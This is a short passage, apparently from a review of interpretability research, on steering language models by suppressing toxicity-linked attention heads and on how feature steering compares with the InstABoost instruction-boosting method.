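Steering can also target heads by topic. Kadem and Zheng report that Basile and colleagues (2025) suppressed 32 heads linked to toxic language and reduced toxic outputs by 34 to 51 percent, much more than suppressing random heads did. But the truthfulness experiment showed that a comparison using only one kind of edit can exaggerate how much the chosen heads differ from others.

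Interventions on features, such as steering colour in the banana experiment and charge in folding models, test an explanation more strictly than InstABoost does. Their effects followed from specific claims about what the features represent, while a general boost to an instruction could work under many different accounts of what the heads do. However, feature steering takes far more preparation than InstABoost, which needs only the marked instruction and one constant.
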